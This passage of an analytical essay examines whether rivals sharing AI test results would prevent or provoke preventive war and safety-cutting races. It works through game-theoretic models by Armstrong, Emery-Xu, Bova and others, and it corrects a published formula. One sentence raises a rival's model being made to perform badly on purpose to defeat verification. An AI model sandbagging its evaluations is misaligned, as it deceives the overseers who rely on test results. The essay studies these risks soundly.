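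Suppose B can choose whether to rise. If it doesn't, it gets 0.4 today and 0.4 tomorrow, or 0.8 in total. If it starts a programme openly and A attacks, it gets only 0.4 in total. So B doesn't start one, and A has no reason to attack. But if B could keep the programme secret until it was complete, it would get 0.4 today and 0.9 tomorrow, minus the programme's cost. A knows that B is tempted to do this, and Debs and Monteiro find that A may attack even without conclusive evidence of a programme.

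News of B's programme can therefore prevent a war if it reaches A while B can still stop, but it can cause one if B's rise is already under way and no one can stop it. Governments have only partial control over AI development. A government can cancel a data centre or forbid a training run, but it can't make its researchers forget a better algorithm, and companies have commercial reasons to continue. Rivals that exchanged results early and often would probably have more time to change course than rivals that revealed a large lead all at once.

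### Inspections that would help the inspector attack

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection close enough to catch cheating may also expose the inspected side to attack. Inspectors who look for banned weapons at a military base also learn how the base is laid out and what else is there. This risk may keep rivals from agreeing to limits and checking that they hold, even if each side can see what the other is building.

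In their model, A monitors B, which might secretly arm. The level of monitoring is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm. It has to be high enough to deter B from cheating, but low enough that A would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it learns.

Suppose that, in any period, an attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success, which would raise it by 2. Cheating then gains B 0.3 on average. A can offer B a reward worth 0.5 for complying and withdraw it if B's attempt succeeds or is detected. The expected loss of the reward offsets the gain from cheating only if B has at least a 60% chance of losing it. A must therefore have at least a 50% chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded (20% + 50% of the remaining 80% is 60%).

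Suppose also that any monitoring with more than a 70% chance of detection would reveal so much about B's defences that A would prefer to attack. A deal is then possible at any level from 50% to 70%. If A would prefer to attack at anything above 40%, no level would lead both sides to keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal with inspections is that the lowest level that deters cheating must not exceed the highest level that is safe for the inspected side. They count a level as safe if what A could gain from exploiting its access, plus what B could gain from shutting out the inspectors and arming, does not exceed everything the two sides have to share.

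A doesn't need inspections if its spies and satellites already provide enough information. If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. On this theory, arms control fails because inspections also reveal other information about B, and general distrust alone is not enough to prevent a deal.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work and were also his homes. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts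 to overthrow him. Saddam had good reason to refuse, but many American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. They reached no agreement on air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspections would reveal its low stocks of war material, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany.

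A narrower inspection can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site in either country at any time, but later realised that it couldn't accept this itself. For the treaty that abolished land-based intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a production site was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the others.

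Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND. Nuclear inspectors visit specialised plants and learn little about a country's other forces, but AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and the same model may serve either. They think AI inspectors would probably have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which no leading power would show a rival. They conclude that efforts to control AI itself will fail, and suggest that states and companies agree to mark military AI systems so that others can tell them from civilian ones.

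That conclusion may be too strong for an exchange of test results, which would reveal far less than a full inspection. But a rival could hold back its best model or make it perform badly on purpose, and ruling that out would require some of the access that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse. An AI equivalent of the missile sensor would have to confirm which model took a test without revealing how the model works.

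### Whether a state would attack an AI programme

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could create an extreme commitment problem. States usually keep agreements partly because breaking them has consequences, such as lost trade or hostile alliances. A country that gained overwhelming power from superintelligence would no longer have to worry about those consequences. Rivals might therefore attack a country they believed was close to building it. That country's promises of restraint would be easier to believe if it built its AI to refuse any order to subdue other nations and its rivals could check that it had done so.

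Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power this far. In his essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses to include superintelligence, is unlikely to let one country disarm another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads and destroy them at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop an enemy from smuggling bombs in. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

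In Powell's inequality, nuclear weapons keep *D* small and make *d* very large, so a laggard that had them would gain little from a preventive war. As with misjudged strength, the more likely danger is sabotage that stays below the nuclear threshold, where *d* is much smaller.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to become invincible may attack just as readily as if it were right. He advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military potential of AGI. The newsletter Import AI notes that informing policymakers about how powerful AI could become may itself make them more willing to consider an attack.

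Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. They judge the probability low in absolute terms, but an attack seems more likely when a state wants to preserve its own AGI monopoly than when it wants to prevent a rival's. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. These are informed judgements rather than measured frequencies, since they come from applying a framework of political variables to imagined situations.

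The two-period example suggests a reason for the second finding. A state without AGI does not know whether the technology will be decisive, which makes it more willing to wait. A state that already has AGI knows much better what it would lose by sharing the advantage, and may expect an easier war. The leader would then be in A's position and the laggard in that of the rising B, and the most dangerous test result would be one that showed the laggard about to catch up. A laggard that learned it was far behind would not necessarily attack. The Soviet Union did not attack when the United States revealed its missile superiority in 1961. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy the technology, in which case China would gain more from spying than from bombing.

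In the same collection, Sarah Kreps sees ignorance as the greater danger. She thinks rivals are most likely to miscalculate during a long period when neither knows how close the other is to AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Her argument applies when A's initial 90% estimate is wrong, but it doesn't address the case where the truth would alarm A just as much.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic than Burdette and Demelash about hostile acts short of war. He models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by acting against the other even though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons or possible pre-emptive strikes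 to the model makes matters worse, as does repeating the game, even though repetition often makes cooperation easier. The two sides have more reason to cooperate once Root includes the growing danger of a disaster that would harm both.

Information about who is ahead would not help in the simplest version of Root's game, because sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Evidence of a shared danger might help, because it would change what each side could gain from racing.

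### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr summarise it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, and because each state would know this, none would try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other.

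The logic is close to Debs and Monteiro's, and it depends on each side being able to see the other's progress. In the example where B can choose to start a programme, B gets 0.8 from restraint, 1.3 from a secret programme that succeeds, and 0.4 if A finds out in time and attacks. Ignoring what the programme costs, B is better off with restraint only if the chance of discovery is at least 56%. False alarms weaken the deterrent further. If A attacks by mistake a quarter of the time when B has done nothing, restraint is worth only 0.7, and the required chance of discovery rises to 67%.

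Another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that real governments could meet these requirements, because intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war and there is no obvious point at which to attack. It also argues that the threat is not credible, because without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Iran bombed some of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but damaging a few buildings is much easier than stopping a great power's whole AI programme.

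Shared test results could improve the intelligence and might give both sides a threshold they recognised. But a nervous rival would also learn from them when to strike. Mueller describes a similar conflict between protection and reassurance. Openness may make rivals less suspicious but also better able to attack. A state that hides and hardens its data centres is safer from sabotage but removes the vulnerability that the deterrent depends on.

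*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on withstanding whatever happens on the way to AGI, including a rival gaining new military capabilities, instead of trying to win the race or hold others back. In the two-period example, A attacks a rising B because A can expect no more than 0.1 tomorrow. If A could make itself resilient enough to be sure of 0.3 tomorrow, peace would be worth up to 1.3 to A, and learning the truth about B's rise would not give A a reason to attack.

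## Why rivals who know they are close cut safety

Two governments can do harm by learning how close their race is, even if neither ever considers war, because each may neglect safety to win. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how this information hazard could arise, first in a 2013 report and then in *AI & Society* in 2016.

In their model, *n* teams compete, and each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. The team with the highest score (capability *c* minus safety level *s*) wins, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

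A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point of score, and *μ* is the largest possible capability gap between two teams. A higher *μ* therefore means that capability matters more compared with recklessness. If *μ* is 4, abandoning all precautions makes up only a quarter of the largest gap. If *μ* is 0.5, the gain is twice the largest gap, so the weakest team could beat the strongest one by being reckless.

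### When both racers know the lead

Suppose again that the leader has a capability of 1.0 and the laggard 0.8, that both know this, and that enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader takes every precaution, the laggard can win by cutting its safety level to just below 0.8. The leader can then win by cutting its own level slightly, the laggard can respond with another small cut, and so on until the laggard has no precautions left. The laggard's score is then 0.8, and the leader can beat it only with a safety level just below 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance that the race ends in disaster.

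A less hostile laggard stops sooner. Let *Δ* be the lead and *s* the leader's safety level. To win, the laggard must choose a level below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *Δ*, which means that *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, so its safety level is

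*s* = *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is larger than 1.

| Known lead | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | none |
| 1 or more | none | none |

If there are more than two teams, only the gap between the best two matters, because every other team is even further behind.

A larger lead gives the leader more time for safety work. *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* gives the example of a control system that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is working. A leader that is a year ahead can finish that work and still win, but one that is only a month ahead would probably be overtaken by a less careful rival if it took the time.

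### When racers know less

If a team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it takes more risks when it is weak. Cutting safety costs a team something only if it wins, and a weak team seldom wins. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. (With *n* teams, the divisor is *en* − *e* + 1.)

An example shows why this is an equilibrium. When *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and beats half of all possible rivals. Rivals also set their safety at half their capability, so their scores are only half as far apart as their capabilities. If the team cuts its safety by 0.1, it therefore beats every rival with a capability of up to 1.2, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. Each extra win is worth about 0.5, so the team gains about 0.05. But in the half of cases where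 it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by 10 percentage points, so the team loses 0.05. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. No team has reason to think it is so weak that it has little to lose by cutting safety. With two teams (*n* = 2), *μ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, the formula gives 1, which is complete safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, worth about 0.05, but would lose 0.05 through added risk in the races it was going to win anyway.

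### How the three cases compare

The risk of disaster in any particular race depends on the teams' capabilities. For two teams, the total risk is the average over all the capabilities they could have.

| Enmity | *μ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

In the first two rows, private information is safer than public information. In the third, public information is safer.

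When *μ* is at least 1 + *e*, the total risk for two teams is (1 + *e*)²/(3*μ*²) with private information and *e*/*μ* − *e*²/(3*μ*²) with public information. The public risk is close to *e*/*μ* when *μ* is large. Doubling *μ* therefore divides the private risk by four but only roughly halves the public risk, as the first two rows show.

Private information is dangerous only when the winner is weak, which means both teams must be weak, since the stronger one wins. Doubling *μ* halves the chance that any one team falls below a given capability, so it cuts the chance that both do to a quarter. Public information is dangerous when the teams are close in capability, however strong they are. Doubling *μ* only halves the chance that the second team lands within a given distance of the first.

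The averages don't show how differently the risk is spread across races with public and private information. At an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, about 10% of races with public information have a disaster risk above 90%, compared with 1% of races with private information. But a quarter of races with public information are completely safe, because the lead is at least 1, while almost none with private information are. For example, if the two capabilities are 1.5 and 0.2, a leader that knows only its own capability runs a 25% risk of disaster, and public information would remove that risk. If they are 1.0 and 0.8, public information raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

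The effect of adding competitors also depends on whether teams know each other's capabilities. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk with public information from about 10% to 22%, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With private information, the risk falls from 3% to about 1%, because a disaster would require all five teams to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues don't think this drop is much of a reason to split teams up, since the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

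### What the result says about secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues showed that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Whether private information is safer than public information depends on enmity and *μ*. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas make public information safer whenever *μ* is below about 1.67. At an enmity of 0.25, that threshold rises to about 2.17. At an enmity of 1, public information is never safer, although it is no more dangerous than private information when *μ* is 1 or less.

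Many summaries leave out the paper's finding that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low enough. Even the paper's own abstract says, without qualification, that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. A footnote in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* reports that, in one simple model, greater transparency about capabilities would on average make the race worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also mentions only the danger of knowing too much about a rival's progress. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) does include the finding about low enmity.

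The omission matters because racers who test their own models can't return to the safest case, in which no racer knows even its own capability. If a government hides its scores from a rival, the result is the private case, in which each racer knows only its own capability.

Secrecy also does little to make hostile racers safer when they already know they are close. Adding the same amount to every team's capability changes nothing in the model, so *μ* is the width of the range of possible capabilities. Suppose two racers with an enmity of 1 can tell from each other's products that their capabilities are within 0.2. The risk of disaster is then about 93%, whether or not they exchange exact scores. At any lower enmity, exchanging scores would make them slightly safer. The model supports secrecy most clearly when racers are very hostile and, as far as they know, might be far apart in capability.

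Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to share more when *μ* and enmity are low, and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements. That harm could outweigh the benefit of secrecy, because enmity strongly affects risk. At an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, exchanging scores raises the risk from 33% to 42%. But if the exchange also reduced enmity to 0.5, the risk would fall to 23%, and any reduction to below about 0.76 would bring it under 33%. Enmity is fixed in the model, so we can't use it to predict whether openness would have this effect.

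### The jump in reward at the finish

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the result in a comment on the essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018). According to the essay, a jump in the rewards causes the race to the bottom. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, so a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. The essay's general point is that a finite gain always outweighs an infinitesimal loss.

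Without the jump, cutting safety may not benefit a racer. Suppose two racers each have an even chance of winning and a safety level of 0.90, and one can raise its chance of winning to 52% by cutting its safety to 0.88. At an enmity of 0.4, the cut lowers the value of the race to that racer from 0.720 to 0.717, so it stays careful. At an enmity of 1, the cut raises the value from 0.450 to 0.458, so it still has a weak reason to be less careful. According to the essay's rule for two racers, a racer should move resources from safety to speed only if the proportional fall in its chance of a safe outcome, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the proportion of value it expects to lose if the other side wins.

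Shah was puzzled that knowing more could make teams less safe, and thought the jump explained this better than the paper did. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell whether a small cut will win the race, so it expects the cut to raise its chance of winning only a little. Anything else that made the winner hard to predict would also smooth out the jump, and ignorance would then matter less for safety. Shah thinks real races mostly lack such jumps, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. He concluded that letting teams know somewhat more about each other probably isn't a problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that adding luck to the model can make public information safer than private information.

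Uncertainty about who will win is the stronger of Shah's two reasons, because it removes the jump itself. The value of coming second only makes the jump smaller, and Armstrong and colleagues already allow for it through enmity. It still helps his case, because at an enmity of 0.2 and a *μ* of 2, the risk is 12% with private information and just under 10% with public information. His argument also fits companies better than states. A company can do well with the second-best product, but a government may fear that coming second would leave it at its rival's mercy.

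Laboratories would still race without the jump. Another reader of the essay suggested that most of the bad incentives come from the steady rewards for slightly stronger AI, which a developer needs to pay for its next round of research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this smoother kind of contest, in which arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on the share of computing power they devote to research would lengthen this to 69 months.

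Gan separates two causes of the haste, the prize and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. If full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which he removes the causes. If the risk is 25%, the prize accounts for 44%. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. He set the strength of the competition to produce that pace, so his calculation isn't independent evidence that the competition is that strong.

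In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common limit, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, two evenly matched teams that know they are level abandon safety completely, because either can still get ahead by dropping its precautions. Exchanging test scores is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model, since the racers learn that they are level but either can still pull ahead. Publishing research with a delay, as real laboratories do, may be no better, because it can narrow the leader's advantage without removing the reward for being first.

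### Disasters worse than defeat

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is worth 0, and at maximum enmity so is a rival's victory. A trailing team that expects to lose would therefore be no worse off after a disaster, so it is willing to give up every precaution. Most people would think a disaster that killed everyone was much worse than coming second.

Suppose a disaster is worth −*D* instead of 0. The laggard now has more to lose by overtaking recklessly, and by the same reasoning as before, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*(1 + *D*)/*e*, again up to 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 90% if *D* is 0 and 80% if *D* is 1. It disappears if *D* is 9, meaning disaster is nine times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Two racers who feared disaster that much could safely learn that they were only 0.1 apart. But in an exact tie, the leader's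 safety level is still zero no matter how large *D* is, because even the smallest cut in safety wins the race.

Roussel and colleagues also assume that a disaster can be worse than defeat, but in their model each state can only pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster. States therefore can't keep making the small safety cuts that make a tie so dangerous. When two states are nearly level and the harm from losing control seems low, both race. When the harm seems high enough, each does better to pause whatever the other does. In between, there can be two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on trust.

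Governments act on how dangerous they believe AI to be. If two states exchanged scores and found themselves level, the effect would therefore depend partly on what other evidence they had seen. A government that dismisses warnings about losing control will behave as if *D* were small.

### The loser's accidents

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk of disaster from the winner's safety alone. This matters most in a close race with public information, where the laggard gives up even more safety than the leader. At an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader has a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard has none, so the model's risk of disaster is 50%. If there is also a 20% chance that the laggard finishes its project anyway and causes its own disaster, the risk rises to 60%.

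With private information, even a laggard keeps some of its precautions, since it doesn't know it is behind. Counting the loser's accidents therefore strengthens the case for secrecy in close races. Counting them matters less when the lead is 1 or more, because a laggard that knows it can't win has no reason to be reckless. Gan does count such accidents, and in his model a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

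### Races in which the racers can respond or make a deal

Teams in the model choose their safety levels only once. In a longer race, each could react to what the other did, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding internal capabilities then makes restraint harder to sustain. Teams in the model also can't make agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest could help in the most dangerous races.

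Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the same model, in which every firm promises to give a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The winner keeps less and the losers value what it gives away, so the difference between winning and losing is smaller. This has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

Suppose two firms with an enmity of 1 know that the leader is 0.2 ahead. Without a deal, the risk of disaster is 80%, so the race is worth 0.2 to the leader and nothing to the laggard. Now suppose each firm regards a donation as 80% as good as keeping the money itself, whichever firm makes it, and both promise to donate five sixths of the prize. A safe victory is then worth 0.83 to the winner and 0.67 to the loser. The laggard could overtake only by cutting its safety level below 0.8, which would leave it with less than 0.67, so it doesn't try. The leader can take every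 precaution, and both firms are better off than without the deal.

The closer the two firms are, the more they gain from such a deal, because their race would be more dangerous without it. Bova and colleagues find that firms that know each other's capabilities are often more willing to join than firms that don't yet know their own. So the knowledge that makes a race dangerous when firms can't cooperate can help them reach an agreement when they can. But when enmity is high and there are many competitors, it can be easier to agree before anyone knows who is ahead. And a firm with a lead large enough for complete safety has no reason to join, since it would give up part of the prize for no extra safety.

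Exchanging scores before reaching an agreement is therefore a gamble. The racers may be safer than under secrecy if the talks succeed, but if the talks fail, the racers still know how close they are. An agreement also depends on the winner keeping its promise after the race. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with an AI windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

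## How chance in research changes the result

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research is less predictable, since a weaker laboratory may happen to try the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2023) keep most of the earlier model for a race between two states and add luck.

A state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level, which is what the earlier model calls its score. The chance that state A beats state B is

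Pr(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*A − *k*B))),

where exp(*z*) means 2.718 raised to the power *z*. The number *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, as opposed to luck. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is a refinement of an existing one.

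Suppose two states are equally capable, take every precaution and have an enmity of 1. Each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.50 to each. If one state cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, it gains a lead of 0.1 but accepts a 10% risk of disaster if it wins.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Value of the race after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.47 |
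| 6 | 64.6% | 0.58 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.89 |

At *m* = 1 the cut isn't worth making. At 6 it is, and at 50 it is very tempting.

The same reasoning gives the equilibrium for two racers who know they are level. If one of them cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by about *md*/4. Each extra win is worth *es*, where *e* is enmity, so the gain is *mdes*/4. But the cut also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the half of races that it would have won anyway, which costs *d*/2. The gain and the loss are equal when

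*s* = 2/(*me*), or 1 if 2/(*me*) is larger than 1.

When chance affects the result, two equally capable racers keep all their precautions if *me*, the decisiveness of the race (*m*) multiplied by the rivals' enmity (*e*), is 2 or less. Without chance, they would abandon them. Because only the product matters, a very decisive race is dangerous even between fairly friendly rivals. At *m* = 50 and an enmity of 0.1, two equally capable racers still run a 60% risk of disaster.

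### Two opposite effects of publicity

When racers learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they find they are close. The table shows the risk of disaster in the model when enmity is 0.9 and both racers know the lead.

| Known lead | *m* = 2 | *m* = 6 | *m* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 63% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 46% | 51% |
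| 1 | 5% | 10% | under 1% |

Luck makes close races much safer, but it can make unequal ones slightly more dangerous. With a lead of 1 and *m* = 6, the leader takes every precaution, while the laggard takes only about 30% of them because skipping the rest gives it roughly a 15% chance of winning. At *m* = 50, where luck matters less, the laggard has almost no chance of winning, so its recklessness adds little danger.

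People also take risks when they are behind. Players did so in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where an unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. The paper concludes that a taste for risk alone does not explain these choices. But the player with the most steps won, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if luck could overturn a lead.

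Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information calms the race more when *m* is low, and that the race to the bottom is stronger when *m* is high. When *μ* (the highest possible capability) is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, they find that private information is riskier up to an *m* of about 6 and public information is riskier above that.

Their explanation is that racers who know they are close respond strongly to changes in *m*. When *m* is very high, each can win by cutting slightly more safety than the other, so both take few precautions. As *m* falls, cutting safety improves their chances less, so both become more careful. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind. Their rivals are usually some distance away in performance, so a moderate fall in *m* changes the weak states' chances less, and their safety rises more slowly.

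In a simulation with *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.9 (the figure's caption gives 1), one state's capability is fixed at 0.5 while its rival's varies. With public information and an infinite *m*, the race is most dangerous when the rival's capability is also 0.5, because both states then abandon safety. At *m* = 5, the formula for equally capable racers gives a safety level of 44%. The same change in *m* has a much smaller effect when information is private.

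As in the earlier model, having no information is never riskier than having private information.

### Problems with the comparison

For an infinite *m*, Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition for public information to be riskier than private information:

*μ* > ((*e* + 1)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*).

The cube is a mistake. It appears both in the August 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues and in the published article, but it doesn't follow from the earlier model's formulas. For two teams and a *μ* of at least 1 + *e*, multiplying both risk formulas by 3*μ*² shows that public information is riskier when 3*eμ* − *e*² is greater than (1 + *e*)², which means that

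*μ* > ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*).

The difference can reverse the advice about transparency. At an enmity of 0.5, the printed threshold is 2.42, but it should be 1.67. If *μ* is 2, the printed condition implies that public information is no riskier than private, but the risk is actually 23% with public information and 19% with private.

Neither version applies to the parameters that produce the crossover at *m* = 6, because 1.44 is less than 1 + *e*. The earlier model's formulas for that range give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases. The two curves must therefore meet again as *m* becomes infinite, even though public information is riskier above *m* = 6 in the paper's figure. The figure shows a borderline case, and with a higher *μ* public information would remain riskier however large *m* became.

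The part of the figure where luck matters has a more serious problem. If *μ* is close to zero, every state has almost the same capability and there is nothing to hide, so all three information cases should be equally risky. But at an enmity of 1 and *m* = 3, the paper's formulas give a risk of 33% with no information or public information, and 54% with private information.

The private-information formula treats differences in capability as differences in performance. But weaker states take fewer precautions, so they are closer to their rivals in performance than in capability. The formula therefore overstates how much a small gain improves a state's odds, and so overstates the temptation to cut safety. This error disappears when *m* is infinite, because the more capable state then wins no matter how small its lead in performance.

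A simpler version of the race avoids the formula. Suppose each state's capability is either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability, and enmity is 0.9. Solving directly for each state's best choice gives these risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness *m* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 19% | 21% |
| 6 | 37% | 50% | 55% |

Public information is slightly riskier at both levels of decisiveness. A reversal is still possible with other parameters, but the published crossover is not good evidence for one. The case for public information when luck matters is therefore weaker than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. Luck makes the race safer in all three cases and makes it much less dangerous for racers to learn that they are level. In the example, public information adds 5 percentage points of risk at *m* = 6 but only 2 at *m* = 3. A modest benefit from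 openness, such as greater trust, could outweigh a 2-point increase.

The earlier model's exception for low enmity and low *μ* still stands, because it doesn't depend on luck or on the faulty formula.

### Shared accidents and shared prizes

Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow for accidents that the loser causes, by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. The winner's level has a weight of *γ*, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has 1 − *γ*.

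For two racers who know they are level, the equilibrium becomes

*s* = 2[*γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*)]/(*me*), again up to 1.

At an enmity of 1 and *m* = 4, each racer has a safety level of 0.5 if only the winner's safety counts. If both racers' safety counts equally, each racer's level falls to 0.25, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each precaution still reduces a racer's performance by the same amount, but the racer gets only part of the benefit when it wins. When it loses, its precautions make its rival's victory safer, which is worth nothing to it at an enmity of 1. Countries have a similar reason to do too little about pollution that crosses borders.

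If enmity is below 1, a weak state also has a reason to be more careful, because its own accident could spoil an outcome it values even when it loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say in an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper that this effect is weaker than the opposing one, so giving the loser more influence over safety makes the race more dangerous. Simulations with public information, using the figure's parameters and an *m* of 5 or 10, give the same result.

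In the earlier example with a lead of 1 and *m* = 6, the laggard drops 70% of its precautions, but the basic model counts this only in the 15% of races that the laggard wins. If the laggard's accidents also count when it loses, learning that the racers are far apart is less reassuring.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable racers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. In the extended model, states with moderately high capability become the most dangerous, and they win more often than weak states.

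Bova and colleagues used the same three information cases in 2021 to study their windfall clause. If firms sign the clause before they know anyone's capabilities, it guarantees complete safety only if the winner gives away the whole prize, because the firms might turn out to be equally capable. Firms that already know there is a gap between their capabilities can choose a smaller donation suited to that gap.

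The model leaves out chance, and adding it would make an early clause less demanding. Suppose two equally capable firms have an enmity of 1, *m* is 6, and each firm values money it donates at 80% of money it keeps. Pledging about 71% of the prize would lower their effective enmity to one third, which is enough for both to take every precaution.

### How decisive an AI race is

Test scores can't give a value for *m*, because the model measures performance in units of what a racer would gain by dropping every precaution. But the size of the gaps between real developers, and how quickly a lead might grow, give some idea of whether *m* is high or low.

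Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the open-weight models have been four months behind on average.

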